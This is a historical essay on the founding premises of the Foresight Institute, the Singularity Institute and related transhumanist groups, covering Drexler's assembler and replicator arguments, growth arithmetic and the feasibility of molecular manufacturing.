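# The founding assumptions of early nanotechnology and artificial intelligence advocacy groups

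## The organisations, their founders and their founding documents

Between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, a handful of small non-profit groups, most of them American, formed around the belief that a coming technology would remake human life. The two most important were the Foresight Institute and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Foresight Institute, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson set up in 1986, expected that technology to be molecular manufacturing, which means making products by mechanically positioning molecules with atomic precision. The Singularity Institute, which began in 2000 and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected it to be an artificial intelligence that improves itself. The Extropy Institute, which grew up around the philosopher Max More, looked to many technologies.

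These communities were small and overlapped. Many of Foresight's first members came from the L5 Society, a club for space colony enthusiasts. Foresight created the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in 1991 with money from the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In May 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, rushed to finish a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", his design for a thinking machine, in time for a Foresight gathering, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The first post on Foresight's new blog that month announced the paper. Ten weeks later Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, which later sponsored the conferences of the World Transhumanist Association.

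| Organisation | Year | Founders | Founding text | Central technology | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L5 Society | 1975 | Carolyn and Keith Henson | Gerard O'Neill, "The Colonization of Space" (1974) | Space settlements | To promote O'Neill's plan for colonies in space |
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | K. Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson (some accounts add James Bennett) | Drexler, *Engines of Creation* (1986) | Molecular manufacturing | To secure the benefits of the technologies in the book and avoid their dangers |
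| Extropy Institute | Journal 1988, institute in the early 1990s | Max More, Tom Bell | More's Principles of Extropy (late 1980s onward) | None in particular | To offer a set of values for making sense of new human capabilities |
| Institute for Molecular Manufacturing | 1991 | The Foresight Institute | None of its own at the start; Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* followed in 1992 | Molecular manufacturing | To support research towards molecular manufacturing |
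| World Transhumanist Association | 1998 | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce | Transhumanist Declaration (1998) | None in particular | To win transhumanism a serious hearing, including among academics |
| Singularity Institute | 27 July 2000 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Stoeckel), Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky, "Coding a Transhuman AI", version 2 (2000) | Self-improving AI | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
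| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2002 | Chris Phoenix, Mike Treder | None of its own at the start; Drexler's books served | Molecular manufacturing | To make people aware of the benefits and dangers of advanced nanotechnology |

Sources disagree about some of these entries. Several accounts name Bennett as a third founder of Foresight, but Foresight Institute's *1989*, an anniversary article about its first conference, calls him a founding board member and uses "co-founder" only for Drexler and Peterson. The 1988 founding date sometimes given for the Extropy Institute is that of its magazine, which came first. The timeline says the Singularity Institute took its present name in 2012, while MIRI gives 2013. That difference matters little, but the wording of the institute's purpose is more important.

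### What the words meant

The meaning of "nanotechnology" has changed since 1986, and a good deal of later argument came from people using the word in different senses. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler divided all technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from chipped flint to silicon chips, handles atoms in large groups; even a transistor of the day held trillions of them. Molecular technology, which Drexler also called "nanotechnology", was defined by control, and would handle atoms and molecules individually.

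The later sense of "nanotechnology" is based on size. According to Foresight Institute's history of itself, a British trade journal was already using the word in November 1987 for making or measuring anything with dimensions or tolerances between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The United States government's National Nanotechnology Initiative later adopted a similarly broad definition. A stain-resistant coating with very small particles in it counts as nanotechnology under this definition, but as ordinary bulk chemistry under Drexler's. "Molecular manufacturing" is a less ambiguous name for what he meant.

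Drexler's proposal centred on the *assembler*, a machine that would build almost any stable structure a few atoms at a time. He based the idea on two components of living cells. An enzyme holds small molecules against each other until a bond forms. A ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and adds amino acids one by one to the end of a chain. An assembler would do both jobs, holding a workpiece and following instructions to bond reactive molecules to it at chosen spots, one after another. Unlike a ribosome, which can only add amino acids to the end of a chain, it would use a wide range of molecules and attach them wherever the design required.

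Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), liken the assembler to an industrial robot. The comparison is a good one if the difference in scale is kept in mind. At Foresight's 1989 conference, Drexler outlined a design whose positioning error would have a standard deviation below 0.04 nanometres, a fraction of an atom's width. An assembler that can build copies of itself is a *replicator*.

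*Seed AI* is the Singularity Institute's term for an AI that starts out less able than a person but is designed to understand and rewrite its own program and so become more intelligent. The Institute uses *Singularity* to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, while other people use the word for any very rapid technological change. If assemblers transformed the world in ten years without making anyone more intelligent, that would be a Singularity only in the looser sense.

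*Transhumanism* is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits. *Extropianism* is More's version of it. He defined "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of "entropy", as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The Extropy Institute added that the word is a metaphor and does not refer to a real force. Transhumanism is a view about what people ought to do, so a person could accept everything Drexler wrote about assemblers and still be horrified by the prospect.

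### How to recover a founding premise

A founding premise is a belief about technology or society that a group's existence depended on, as the group's own documents stated it at the time. A fair test is whether the founders would still have had a reason to start the organisation without that belief. Many sincere beliefs fail this test. For instance, Drexler hoped that linked electronic publishing would make it easier to see which technical arguments had been refuted. If he had been wrong, Foresight would have lost a favourite project but kept its purpose.

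Documents written at the time matter because organisations retell their own histories, usually without any dishonesty. A book, mailing-list post or tax return from the period was written before anyone knew how things would turn out, unlike an anniversary page. For Foresight, the best such documents after the book are its newsletters. The National Museum of American History's *Foresight Institute Newsletter Collection* holds an almost complete run from 1987 to January 2004.

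The dates of early documents also matter. Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000. By 1 September, five weeks after the Singularity Institute was founded, he had declared large portions of the plan obsolete, so it is a poor guide to the Institute's programme.

In its annual tax returns for 2000 to 2006, the Institute gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly", self-improving AI, meaning one designed to be and stay benevolent. This suggests that safety was the aim from the start, but MIRI now says that the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that giving such a machine human values would be a problem. The later account deserves some credit, since organisations do not often revise their pasts to look more naive. Charities also complete their returns after the year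 has ended, so the word "Friendly" on the form for 2000 may not date from the founding in July. "Creating Friendly AI", the Institute's long treatment of the subject, came out in 2001. The returns are therefore good evidence of how the Institute described its purpose to the tax authorities, but weaker evidence of what its founders were thinking when they set it up.

### A test case: how much AI was there in 1986?

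Foresight, by contrast, credits itself in retrospect with having foreseen more at the start. In its history, which covers events up to 2017, Foresight Institute describes a set of connected emerging technologies centred on advanced nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with something like the full range of human mental ability. A newcomer would gather that AI had been half of Foresight's focus since 1986. Foresight Institute's *40 Years of Foresight* goes further and lists radical life extension and brain-computer interfaces among the things the institute's founding circle took seriously.

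In the book itself, subtitled *The Coming Era of Nanotechnology*, Drexler gave only one of fifteen chapters to thinking machines. Much of that chapter is about AI as an aid to engineers. His main example is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford that invented and revised its own rules of thumb. Lenat used it to help design the fleets with which he won a national war-game tournament in 1981, and he credited it with about 40 per cent of the designs. He won with its help again the next year. Drexler expected successors to such programs to help design molecular machines and so bring assemblers sooner.

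He was also much surer of assemblers than of artificial intelligence. He wrote that assemblers "definitely are feasible", but that programming a real artificial intelligence would require new science and was therefore "beyond firm projection". He thought only one route to AI seemed guaranteed to work, and it depended on nanotechnology. Molecular machines would map the brain cell by cell, and engineers would then copy its structure in faster hardware without having to understand thought.

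Drexler did consider AI important. He called advanced AI inevitable and warned that it could manoeuvre people out of existence. Marvin Minsky, the MIT pioneer of artificial intelligence who wrote the book's foreword, ranked its possible effects on thinking with those of language and writing, though he too introduced intelligent machines as one of the things people might build after learning to stack atoms. Foresight's historians therefore gave more prominence to an interest in AI that already existed.

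Other evidence also suggests that the group had one central technology, nanotechnology, rather than two. In the abstract of the 1981 paper that preceded the book, Drexler proposed protein design as a path to building devices to atomic specifications, and mentioned computing only as a field that would benefit. When COMPUTE! (1987), a magazine for home-computer owners, introduced the book, it described nanotechnology as the breakthrough. The founders were still writing about gears, shafts and bearings made of molecules in Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, the opening chapter of their popular book *Unbounding the Future* (1991). From 2005 to 2009 the group was called the Foresight Nanotech Institute.

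The change of emphasis appears around 2010, when Foresight held a conference on the "synergy" of molecular manufacturing and AGI. By July 2013, SourceWatch's *Foresight Institute* was quoting a mission statement that named nanotechnology, AI and biotechnology together. Further down the same page, however, Foresight calls atomically precise manufacturing its "primary concern" and says it always was.

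Foresight Institute gives a better account of its interest in AI elsewhere on its site. Once assemblers make production cheap, designing the product may become the largest cost, so the group was interested from its founding in machines that could do engineering design. This account fits the 1986 text closely and makes AI a supporting belief. The case for starting Foresight depends on assemblers and would still stand without the chapter on thinking machines.

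### The four premises

The founding documents of Foresight and the Singularity Institute rest on four beliefs, all of which Drexler stated in 1986.

1. One technology is decisive. Drexler held that advances in medicine, space, computing, production and war all depend on how well people can arrange atoms, so that whoever has assemblers can remake the world or destroy it.
2. That technology is feasible and near. He expected it to sweep the world "within ten to fifty years", that is, between 1996 and 2036.
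3. Nobody can prevent its arrival. Each step towards assemblers would pay for itself, and rival companies and countries would take the steps whether or not any one of them held back. Drexler did allow for two exceptions, worldwide destruction and worldwide controls.
4. Early preparation by a few people can change the outcome. Waiting to see what happened might cost millions of lives, he thought, and perhaps all life on Earth, and it was not too soon to begin building institutions to deal with the danger.

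The case for a small charity devoted to one technology depends on all four assumptions. If many technologies matter about equally, there is no reason to focus on one. If the decisive technology is centuries away, the work is not urgent. If governments could stop it, it might make more sense to campaign for a ban. If a few people cannot affect the outcome, the charity has no purpose.

The Singularity Institute's statement of purpose implies most of the beliefs on the list, with self-improving AI in place of assemblers. Its three founders would not have started a charity to create such an AI unless they believed that it was possible, that it mattered more than what they would otherwise be doing, and that three people could affect how it went. The statement doesn't mention whether anyone could prevent it, so evidence of what they believed about that has to come from the Institute's other writings.

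The Extropy Institute does not fit the first premise well. In a version of his principles revised in 2003, More wrote that they "do not specify particular beliefs, technologies, or policies", so this too is a later self-description. But from the outset, the magazine he started in 1988 covered artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, genetic engineering, life extension and space travel, with no sign that one of them had to matter most.

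## Foresight's argument that self-copying factories would change everything

### The quarrel with limits

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, politicians and scientists. The team used computer models to project population, industry and natural resources. It relied on the old argument that population and production tend to grow exponentially on an Earth of fixed size. The study predicted ecological and economic collapse by the middle of the twenty-first century, according to Turney's (2013) review, *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*. The Club of Rome thought that without strict regulation new technology would only postpone this collapse, according to another book review, Distillations' *A Future without Limits*.

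Scientists and economists attacked the study's methods. In *California Dreamin'*, the historian W. Patrick McCray describes how it still started a fierce argument about whether governments should hold the economy steady, regulate population and perhaps restrict personal freedom. Foresight's founders came out of a movement that rejected the terms of that argument.

Its leading figure was Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who worked on particle accelerators. In autumn 1969 he asked a seminar of his best undergraduates whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. He came to think it was not. Lifting people and materials off even a small planet such as Mars takes a great deal of energy, so he designed enclosed habitats that would orbit freely in space. Colonists would mine the Moon, launch the material with electromagnetic catapults called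 mass drivers, use it to build more habitats, and beam solar power to Earth. O'Neill estimated that the first colony would cost about $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for the Apollo programme. McCray notes that he relied on several optimistic assumptions, including NASA's own cost projections.

A colony that builds colonies also grows exponentially, using raw materials from outside the Earth. Drexler later made self-copying central to his own proposal.

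The L5 Society, which the Hensons started in Tucson, Arizona, was named after one of the places where the gravity of the Earth and the Moon would keep a colony in a fairly stable position. It never had more than about 5,000 members, one of whom called it a "post-graduate camp for space nuts". More than two-thirds of the members were under thirty-five, and about 70 per cent had college degrees.

Drexler was involved in the space colony movement before he thought of the assembler. He wrote in his 1973 application to MIT that he wanted to study space colonies. As a student he worked as O'Neill's research assistant and helped build a prototype mass driver, and he later sat on L5's board. He also worked on solar sails, sheets of metal that sunlight would push through space. The sheets have to be extremely thin, and working out how to make them led him to think about new methods of manufacturing.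 By the late 1970s he had turned to molecules, influenced by progress in microelectronics and protein engineering and by a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman described how small the laws of physics would allow machines to be.

McCray argues in *The Visioneers* (2013) that O'Neill and Drexler were both responding to *The Limits to Growth*. He calls them "visioneers", people who backed their vision of a changed society with detailed engineering studies and then sought money and public support. In his account, molecular manufacturing was Drexler's way around the limits, which was to get far more out of what was already on Earth rather than leave the planet as O'Neill proposed.

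The evidence for this is good in Drexler's case. It includes his application to MIT, his years with O'Neill, and the title he gave the tenth chapter of *Engines of Creation*, "The Limits to Growth". Long afterwards, in an essay for the Oxford Martin School, Drexler still presented the technology as a way to reconcile economic development with limited resources and climate change.

The thesis works less well for O'Neill, who put his question to the seminar three years before *The Limits to Growth* came out. The study cannot have given him the idea, though it did give him an argument and an audience. The thesis also doesn't explain why so many others joined Foresight. Christine Peterson thought Silicon Valley's programmers liked nanotechnology because they already had precise control over bits and loved the prospect of having it over atoms, a reason that has very little to do with resource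 shortages.

Turney finds McCray's material on O'Neill stronger than his material on Drexler. He also doubts that "visioneer" names a distinct kind of person, since many people who build technical systems have visionary moments. Still, he thinks the pairing of the two men works on the whole.

Foresight's founders also learned from L5 what to avoid. James Bennett, the space entrepreneur who helped them, told McCray that they wanted a non-profit organisation to deal with the ideas, but wanted it to be less of a mass movement than L5.

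### From arranging atoms to changing everything

Drexler opened *Engines of Creation* by contrasting coal with diamonds, sand with computer chips, and cancer with healthy tissue. He wrote that the arrangement of atoms separates the cheap from the precious and the sick from the well. Taken literally, this is a slight exaggeration, because sand and chips do not contain quite the same elements. But his argument needed only the weaker claim, which no chemist would dispute, that what an object is and does depends on which atoms it has and how they are arranged.

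An assembler, a machine that could put atoms into almost any stable arrangement, could make almost anything that physics allows. If such a machine is possible, common elements could replace rare ones in many uses. The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space*, a review of Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*, lists carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen as typical raw materials. In 1986 Drexler gave the example of an enzyme-like machine that would lay down carbon atoms in layers to form a diamond fibre more than fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium. This was a direct reply to the fear of scarcity, since nobody expects the world to run out of carbon.

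A machine that can make almost anything can also make another machine like itself. The argument then shifts from the quality of products to their quantity. An ordinary factory makes cars or shoes, and people have to build the next factory. If factories make factories, productive capital doubles at regular intervals, as population does in the pessimists' models. Drexler saw a remedy in the exponential growth that *The Limits to Growth* had presented as the problem.

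He therefore expected every field limited by crude control over atoms, from medicine to war, to change together. Machines smaller than cells could travel through the capillaries and repair tissue. Aerospace companies would buy the diamond fibre by the ton, and military competition would push the technology forward.

His most precise example was a mechanical computer made of rods, with parts a few atoms wide, that would fit into a hundredth of a cubic micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Its signals would move about 100,000 times more slowly than electrical ones but travel only a millionth as far, so they would arrive in a tenth of the time. The machine could therefore be faster than the electronic computers of 1986.

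Drexler compared the combined effect to the industrial revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons arriving at once. *Moses of the Nanoworld* (MIT Technology Review, 1999), which covered Foresight's 1998 conference, summarised the vision as "a belief that nanotech will change everything". According to the article, the founders considered rapid change inevitable and had set up the institute to organise discussion of what would follow.

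The argument is weakest where it moves from what people could make to how their lives would change. Even if doctors could place atoms perfectly, they would still have to find out which arrangement would cure a patient and get the treatment through a clinical trial. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related complaint in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He admires *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book of 1992, and thinks that little in it is likely to be very wrong. He criticizes Drexler's other books where they go well beyond physical science. The claim that everything would change goes beyond it too, because it also depends on economics, law and politics.

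### Sixty-eight billion replicators in ten hours

Drexler illustrated the power of self-copying with a calculation, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints at length. In his replicator, a box supports a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape-like molecule, and conveyors bring in raw materials. Several more arms and a simple computer complete the machine. The computer has about 100 million atoms, and the whole machine has fewer than 150 million. Drexler assumed a billion to leave a wide margin.

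He assumed that the machine would place a million atoms per second, which is about as many molecules as a fast enzyme processes in that time. The rest is arithmetic:

- One copy takes 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 seconds, or nearly seventeen minutes. A bacterium in good conditions takes about as long.
- Ten hours contain 36,000 seconds, which is enough time for 36 rounds of copying.
- If only the original machine makes copies, it makes 36 of them.
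- If every copy also makes copies, the number doubles in each round and reaches 2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736.

Drexler's figure of "over 68 billion" is correct but less impressive than it sounds. If their atoms weigh as much as carbon atoms on average, all 68 billion machines together weigh about 1.4 milligrams. Drexler was also right that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, since that takes about 66 doublings, or a little over eighteen hours.

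The calculation shows the effect of doubling when nothing limits it. Drexler wrote that assemblers need materials, energy and instructions, and he conceded that the chemicals in the bottle would run out long before the replicators could outweigh the planets. But he left these constraints out of the calculation, and they make a large difference to the result.

Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that growth slows as a population nears the number its surroundings can support. A common model is the logistic equation, dN/dt = RN(1 − N/K), where N is the number of replicators, R is their maximum growth rate and K is the largest number the environment can support. While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the term falls towards zero and growth levels off, so a graph of N over time is S-shaped.

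Shortages can begin well before the chemicals run out, because replicators in the middle of a cluster use up what is near them. If only those at the edge can still copy themselves, and the edge moves outward at a steady speed, the population grows as the cube of time. Doubling the time then multiplies the population by eight, whereas under exponential growth from a single machine it would square the population.

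**Energy and heat.** Drexler's passage mentions molecules that supply energy to the motors but gives no figure for power. For a rough estimate, suppose that each atom gives off one electronvolt of waste heat as the arm puts it in place, which is less than a third of the energy in a bond between two carbon atoms. A kilogram of working replicators would then give off about 8 kilowatts, enough to bring a kilogram of water from room temperature to the boil in under a minute. The ton that Drexler reached within a day would give off 8 megawatts. Unless the design wasted less energy, the replicators would have to work more slowly or have a very good cooling system.

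Elsewhere in the book Drexler noted that the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes fewer than one mistake in 100 billion operations. Cells do this by proofreading, and he thought that assemblers might need something similar. Suppose that, in the replication example, a single misplaced atom makes a copy useless. At an error rate of one in 100 billion, about one copy in a hundred fails, and ten hours of copying still produces some 57 billion working replicators. At one in a billion, about 63 per cent of the copies fail, and ten hours produces only about 80,000. Real machines might tolerate a few misplaced atoms, in which case far fewer copies could fail.

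These omissions weaken the example's claim about speed much more than its claim about doubling. If each copy took a day instead of seventeen minutes, the replicators would give off heat at about a ninetieth of the rate, and their number would still pass 68 billion in 36 days. The argument for abundance can hold even if replicators are slow, but they would have to be fast for the change to be sudden or to justify the fear of "grey goo", a runaway of self-copying machines that consume the living world.

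### Growth at the speed of computing

By 2009 Foresight was basing the argument on a much slower machine, the nanofactory. This desktop device would turn simple chemicals into finished products without free-roaming replicators. In a blog post from late that year, *What Foresight is about*, the institute predicted that economic growth would rise from roughly 5 per cent a year to between 70 and 100 per cent. The shift would take about a decade and probably come in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s.

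The new rates come from computing, where chip performance had been doubling every year or two for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. According to the post, the physical economy would match that pace if each nanofactory built another every eighteen months.

These numbers are not quite consistent. Doubling every eighteen months means growing by a factor of 2^(12/18), or 1.59, every twelve. That is 59 per cent a year, which is below the predicted range. Growth of 70 per cent a year requires a copy every sixteen months or slightly less, and growth of 100 per cent requires one every twelve.

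| Time to make one copy | Growth per year | Increase after 10 years | Increase after 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 59% | 102 times | 11 billion times |
| 15.7 months | 70% | 202 times | 330 billion times |
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024 times | 1,100 trillion times |

The slip is small in any one year but becomes large over decades. The post imagines that nanotechnology arrives in 2050 and that the world could then have 10 billion times as much machinery as now, apparently by 2100. Fifty years of doubling every eighteen months would give almost exactly that number, while fifty years of 70 per cent annual growth would give about thirty times as much. The post seems to use the eighteen-month doubling for the machinery and a rounder, higher figure for the growth rate.

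A more serious difficulty is that a factory that copies itself in eighteen months can make nothing else in that time. If it spends half its time making goods for sale, each copy takes three years and growth falls to 26 per cent a year. That would still be about five times the rate that the Foresight Institute took as normal, and it would transform any economy, but it is well below the growth rate of computing.

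The post's forecast that growth will reach such rates is poorly supported. Foresight Institute estimated that agriculture shortened the economy's doubling time by a factor of 250 and the Industrial Revolution by a factor of 60. It assumed that each factor would be about a quarter of the one before, so the next would be 15, cutting the doubling time from fifteen years to one. Foresight itself calls part of this reasoning "a shot in the dark", and two past cases are far too few to establish a pattern. Moore's law is a familiar example of fast growth, but it is no evidence that factories could match it. Chips became more powerful because engineers kept finding ways to make transistors smaller, not because chips copied themselves.

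The institute still drew practical conclusions from the forecast. It cited estimates that climate change would cost 5 per cent of the economy in 2100, which is equivalent to growing by 2.99 per cent a year for a century instead of 3.04. In the post, it argued that this loss looks trivial next to growth of 70 per cent.

Foresight Institute's growth calculation did not account for heat, but a few lines later the institute pointed out that ten billion times as much machinery could not run on fossil fuel. There would not be enough fuel, enough air to burn it in, or anywhere to put the waste heat. Most of the machinery would probably have to be in space, even though the argument had begun as an alternative to O'Neill's space colonies.

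### Did everything depend on one technology?

Copying only multiplies what engineers have already designed. After ten hours, Drexler's bottle contains 68 billion copies of the same machine, but a house or a cure for cancer would need its own design. Drexler acknowledged this limit when he wrote that assemblers would let people build "almost anything we can design". To make a product with trillions of precisely placed atoms, engineers would need to plan where the atoms go.

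He therefore relied on computer-aided design as well. Some of his backers saw a business opportunity in it. John Walker, whose company Autodesk sold design software, read *Engines of Creation* and concluded, in words McCray quotes, that "surely one could not design atomically-precise structures without a molecular CAD system".

In its own history, Foresight Institute describes a synergy between the ability to put atoms where one wants them and the knowledge of which arrangements would be useful. The world described in the book requires both, but in 1986 the two did not have the same standing. Human engineers with ordinary software could do the design work, though more slowly than AI, whereas the assembler had no substitute. Drexler also proposed a way to make some products without designing them. A "disassembler" would take an object apart a few atoms at a time and record where each one had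 been, and assemblers would then build perfect copies from the record.

Whether the great change would come therefore depended on assemblers. Automated design affected how fast it would come and how far it would go beyond copying existing things. The founders relied on automated design most when they claimed that every field would change together, since new medicines, spacecraft and weapons would all need new designs at about the same time.

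### The two features of the 1989 vision

J. Storrs Hall, who had worked on both nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, became Foresight's president in February 2009 (Foresight Institute, *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President*, 2009). The following January, the institute held a conference to mark twenty years since its first. The conference announcement, Foresight Institute's *Foresight 2010*, restates what the founders believed in 1989. It is unsigned but probably by Hall, since it uses the unusual word "autogenous", meaning self-reproducing, which he also used in a signed message to readers, *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*. In that message, he wrote that once autogenous systems took hold, virtually everything would begin to change at the rates of Moore's law.

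According to the announcement, two features found in living things would have made nanotechnology transformative rather than evolutionary. It would work at the scale of atoms with atomic precision, and its machines would reproduce themselves. Twenty years on, the institute judged that researchers had taken up atomic precision with enthusiasm but sorely neglected self-reproduction. Those from biology routinely used self-reproducing components, such as the enzymes that copy DNA, while those from chemistry and surface physics had either missed the idea or not yet made the right tools.

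Atomic precision and self-reproduction support different parts of the 1986 argument. Atomic precision gives stronger fibres, smaller computers and machines that can work inside a cell, but it does not by itself make any of them cheap or plentiful. A laboratory that places atoms perfectly but slowly would change a few industries at most. Exponential growth comes entirely from self-reproduction, which was supposed to change everything and which, on this analysis, could still be missing from a world full of research on very small things.

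Hall's version also fills some gaps in the replication example. The announcement lists growth rates and "feedstock closure" (roughly, whether a system can supply all the materials it needs to copy itself) among questions that look like technical details but turn out to be crucial. They bear on grey goo and on how quickly people might lose their jobs.

But self-reproduction also occurs outside nanotechnology. The examples in the announcement include machine shops that make parts for machine-shop equipment, science as a whole, and a mind that learns. The Foresight Institute therefore planned a conference on everything "from nanofactories to self-improving AIs", and named molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence as the main technologies that might take off exponentially. In 1986 Drexler had treated thinking machines mainly as an aid to design. If self-reproduction is what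 makes a technology transformative, an AI that can improve itself would be transformative even if nobody ever builds an assembler.

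## Whether molecular manufacturing was possible

Foresight assumed in its forecasts of abundance that someone could build an assembler. In 1986 nobody had built one, and no laboratory had the tools to begin. Because he had no prototype, Drexler based his argument on the example of living cells and on calculations of what the known laws of physics allow.

Calling molecular manufacturing possible could mean that the laws of physics permit it, that engineers know a series of steps toward it in which each new tool helps to make the next, or that it is likely to arrive soon. A railway tunnel under the Atlantic breaks no law of physics, but nobody expects one by 2040. In the disputes that followed, people often attacked or defended one of these claims and thought they had settled another.

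### The argument from living cells

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, started from the fact that cells already contain molecular machinery. He drew up a table pairing factory parts with molecules that do the same job. For example, collagen serves as cable, and the flagellum a bacterium swims with has a motor and a drive shaft. Since nature has all these parts, he argued, engineers could combine them into machines of their own.

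In his plan, chemists would first learn to design new proteins, then build protein machines that hold reactive molecules exactly where they should react. Those machines would build tougher ones from compact, strongly bonded solids. The tougher machines could work in a near-vacuum or in extreme heat and cold, where proteins fail.

In 1981 nobody could predict the shape of a natural protein from its amino acid sequence, which seemed to rule out designing new ones. Drexler replied that natural selection favours proteins that fold reliably, whether or not chemists can predict the result, but a designer can choose sequences that fold predictably. There should be plenty of these. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would be 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

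He also answered the objection that organisms would already use such machines if they were any good. Evolution reaches only what a series of small changes leads to. The objection would also imply, he wrote, that bone is a better material than graphite composite and that the wheel is useless.

The analogy with cells supports protein machines quite well. It gives much less support to the dry, tough machines that were meant to follow, because no cell builds things by pressing reactive fragments together in a vacuum. In 1981 Drexler cautiously wrote only that "one may speculate" that such methods could make most structures of technological interest. By 1986 he was writing that assemblers "will be able to bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", although no laboratory had shown in the intervening five years that a protein machine could build a dry one. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility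 of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes his 1986 wording as the definition.

### Exploratory engineering

Drexler relied on calculation for the dry machines. His method, which he called "exploratory engineering", was to describe a machine simple enough to analyse and use established physical law to work out whether it could function, even though nobody could build it yet. Foresight Institute says the method gives confidence about the limits that important technologies will eventually reach, but not about how, when or at what cost they will reach them.

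The problem of heat is a good example. Freitas and Merkle recall in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the early arguments against assemblers were sweeping and appealed to supposedly universal principles. Thermal motion looks like such a principle. Atoms at room temperature never stop jiggling, so a tiny robot arm will shake, perhaps too much to put a molecule in the right place. Standard physics gives the size of the shake:

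σ = √(k_B T / k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the tip's position, T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and k is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, a stiffness of 2.6 newtons per metre gives a σ of 0.04 nanometres, the upper limit for the design Drexler presented in 1989.

Suppose that the sites on a surface are 0.25 nanometres apart, roughly as on diamond, and that the arm fails whenever it strays more than halfway towards one particular neighbour. With a σ of 0.04 nanometres, it fails about once in 1,100 attempts. An arm four times as stiff shakes half as much and fails about once in five billion attempts. A designer can therefore work out by hand that thermal motion rules out floppy arms but not stiff ones.

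Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his MIT doctoral thesis, applied this kind of analysis to whole factories. He concluded that an arm could perform about a million reaction steps a second, as reliably as a computer's switches operate, if the designer chose suitable reactants. An arm a million times shorter than another completes a million times as many strokes when both move at the same speed.

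In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the National Research Council's review of American nanotechnology research, an expert committee suggested that this work might belong to the tradition of Konstantin Tsiolkovski, who in 1903 published an analysis of how rockets could explore space. The comparison is favorable to Drexler's physics but not to his timetable, since the first satellite was launched fifty-four years after Tsiolkovski's analysis. The committee's other example was the space elevator, which has not been built.

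It also identified the method's main weakness, which is that calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to make it. A stone arch stands once the keystone is in, but a drawing of the finished arch doesn't show how to hold up the other stones until then. *Nanosystems* had many designs with this problem. Its manipulator arm contained about four million atoms, and Drexler did not specify where each one went.

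### What laboratories could do

In 1981 Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer of IBM invented the scanning tunnelling microscope. It brings a sharp metal tip to within about a nanometre of a surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap. The current changes so steeply with distance that the instrument can trace individual atoms. The tip can also push atoms into position with atomic precision, but it worked on only one spot at a time, and the instrument filled part of a laboratory bench. The path to molecular manufacturing that Drexler proposed in 1981 did not depend on this microscope.

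Protein design gave Drexler better support. In 1988 Lynne Regan and William DeGrado described alpha-4, a protein they had designed from first principles. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of its size. Drexler pointed out in a note that year that chemists still could not predict how natural proteins fold, so design had indeed come first. This was a success for his argument about easy cases. As machinery, however, alpha-4 was only a bundle of four helices that held its shape.

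The following October, 150 invited researchers from three continents attended Foresight's first conference. According to Foresight Institute, Tracy Handel of the chemical company DuPont presented the first protein designed from scratch, and John Foster of IBM showed how to image atoms and pin single molecules to a surface. Federico Capasso of Bell Labs described transistors that exploited quantum effects. Their work belonged to the early stages of the development Drexler proposed, which would end with the assembler he outlined at the conference.

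Also in 1989, researchers at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. The picture became famous, and it showed that people could put atoms where they wanted them. But xenon hardly bonds to anything, and the letters held together only because the surface was extremely cold. An assembler would have to make strong bonds that last at room temperature.

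Some later experiments came closer. The National Research Council committee described a method that Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois developed in the 1990s. The group coated silicon with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and used current from a microscope tip to remove selected ones. The exposed spots reacted with other chemicals while the remaining hydrogen protected the rest of the surface, even at room temperature. Australian physicists later used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal. In 2000 another team carried out every step of a simple organic reaction with a microscope tip.

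These experiments made positional chemistry much more credible. They also relied heavily on conventional bulk chemistry to make the flat silicon, the hydrogen layer and the sharp tip, which was used only to remove the hydrogen.

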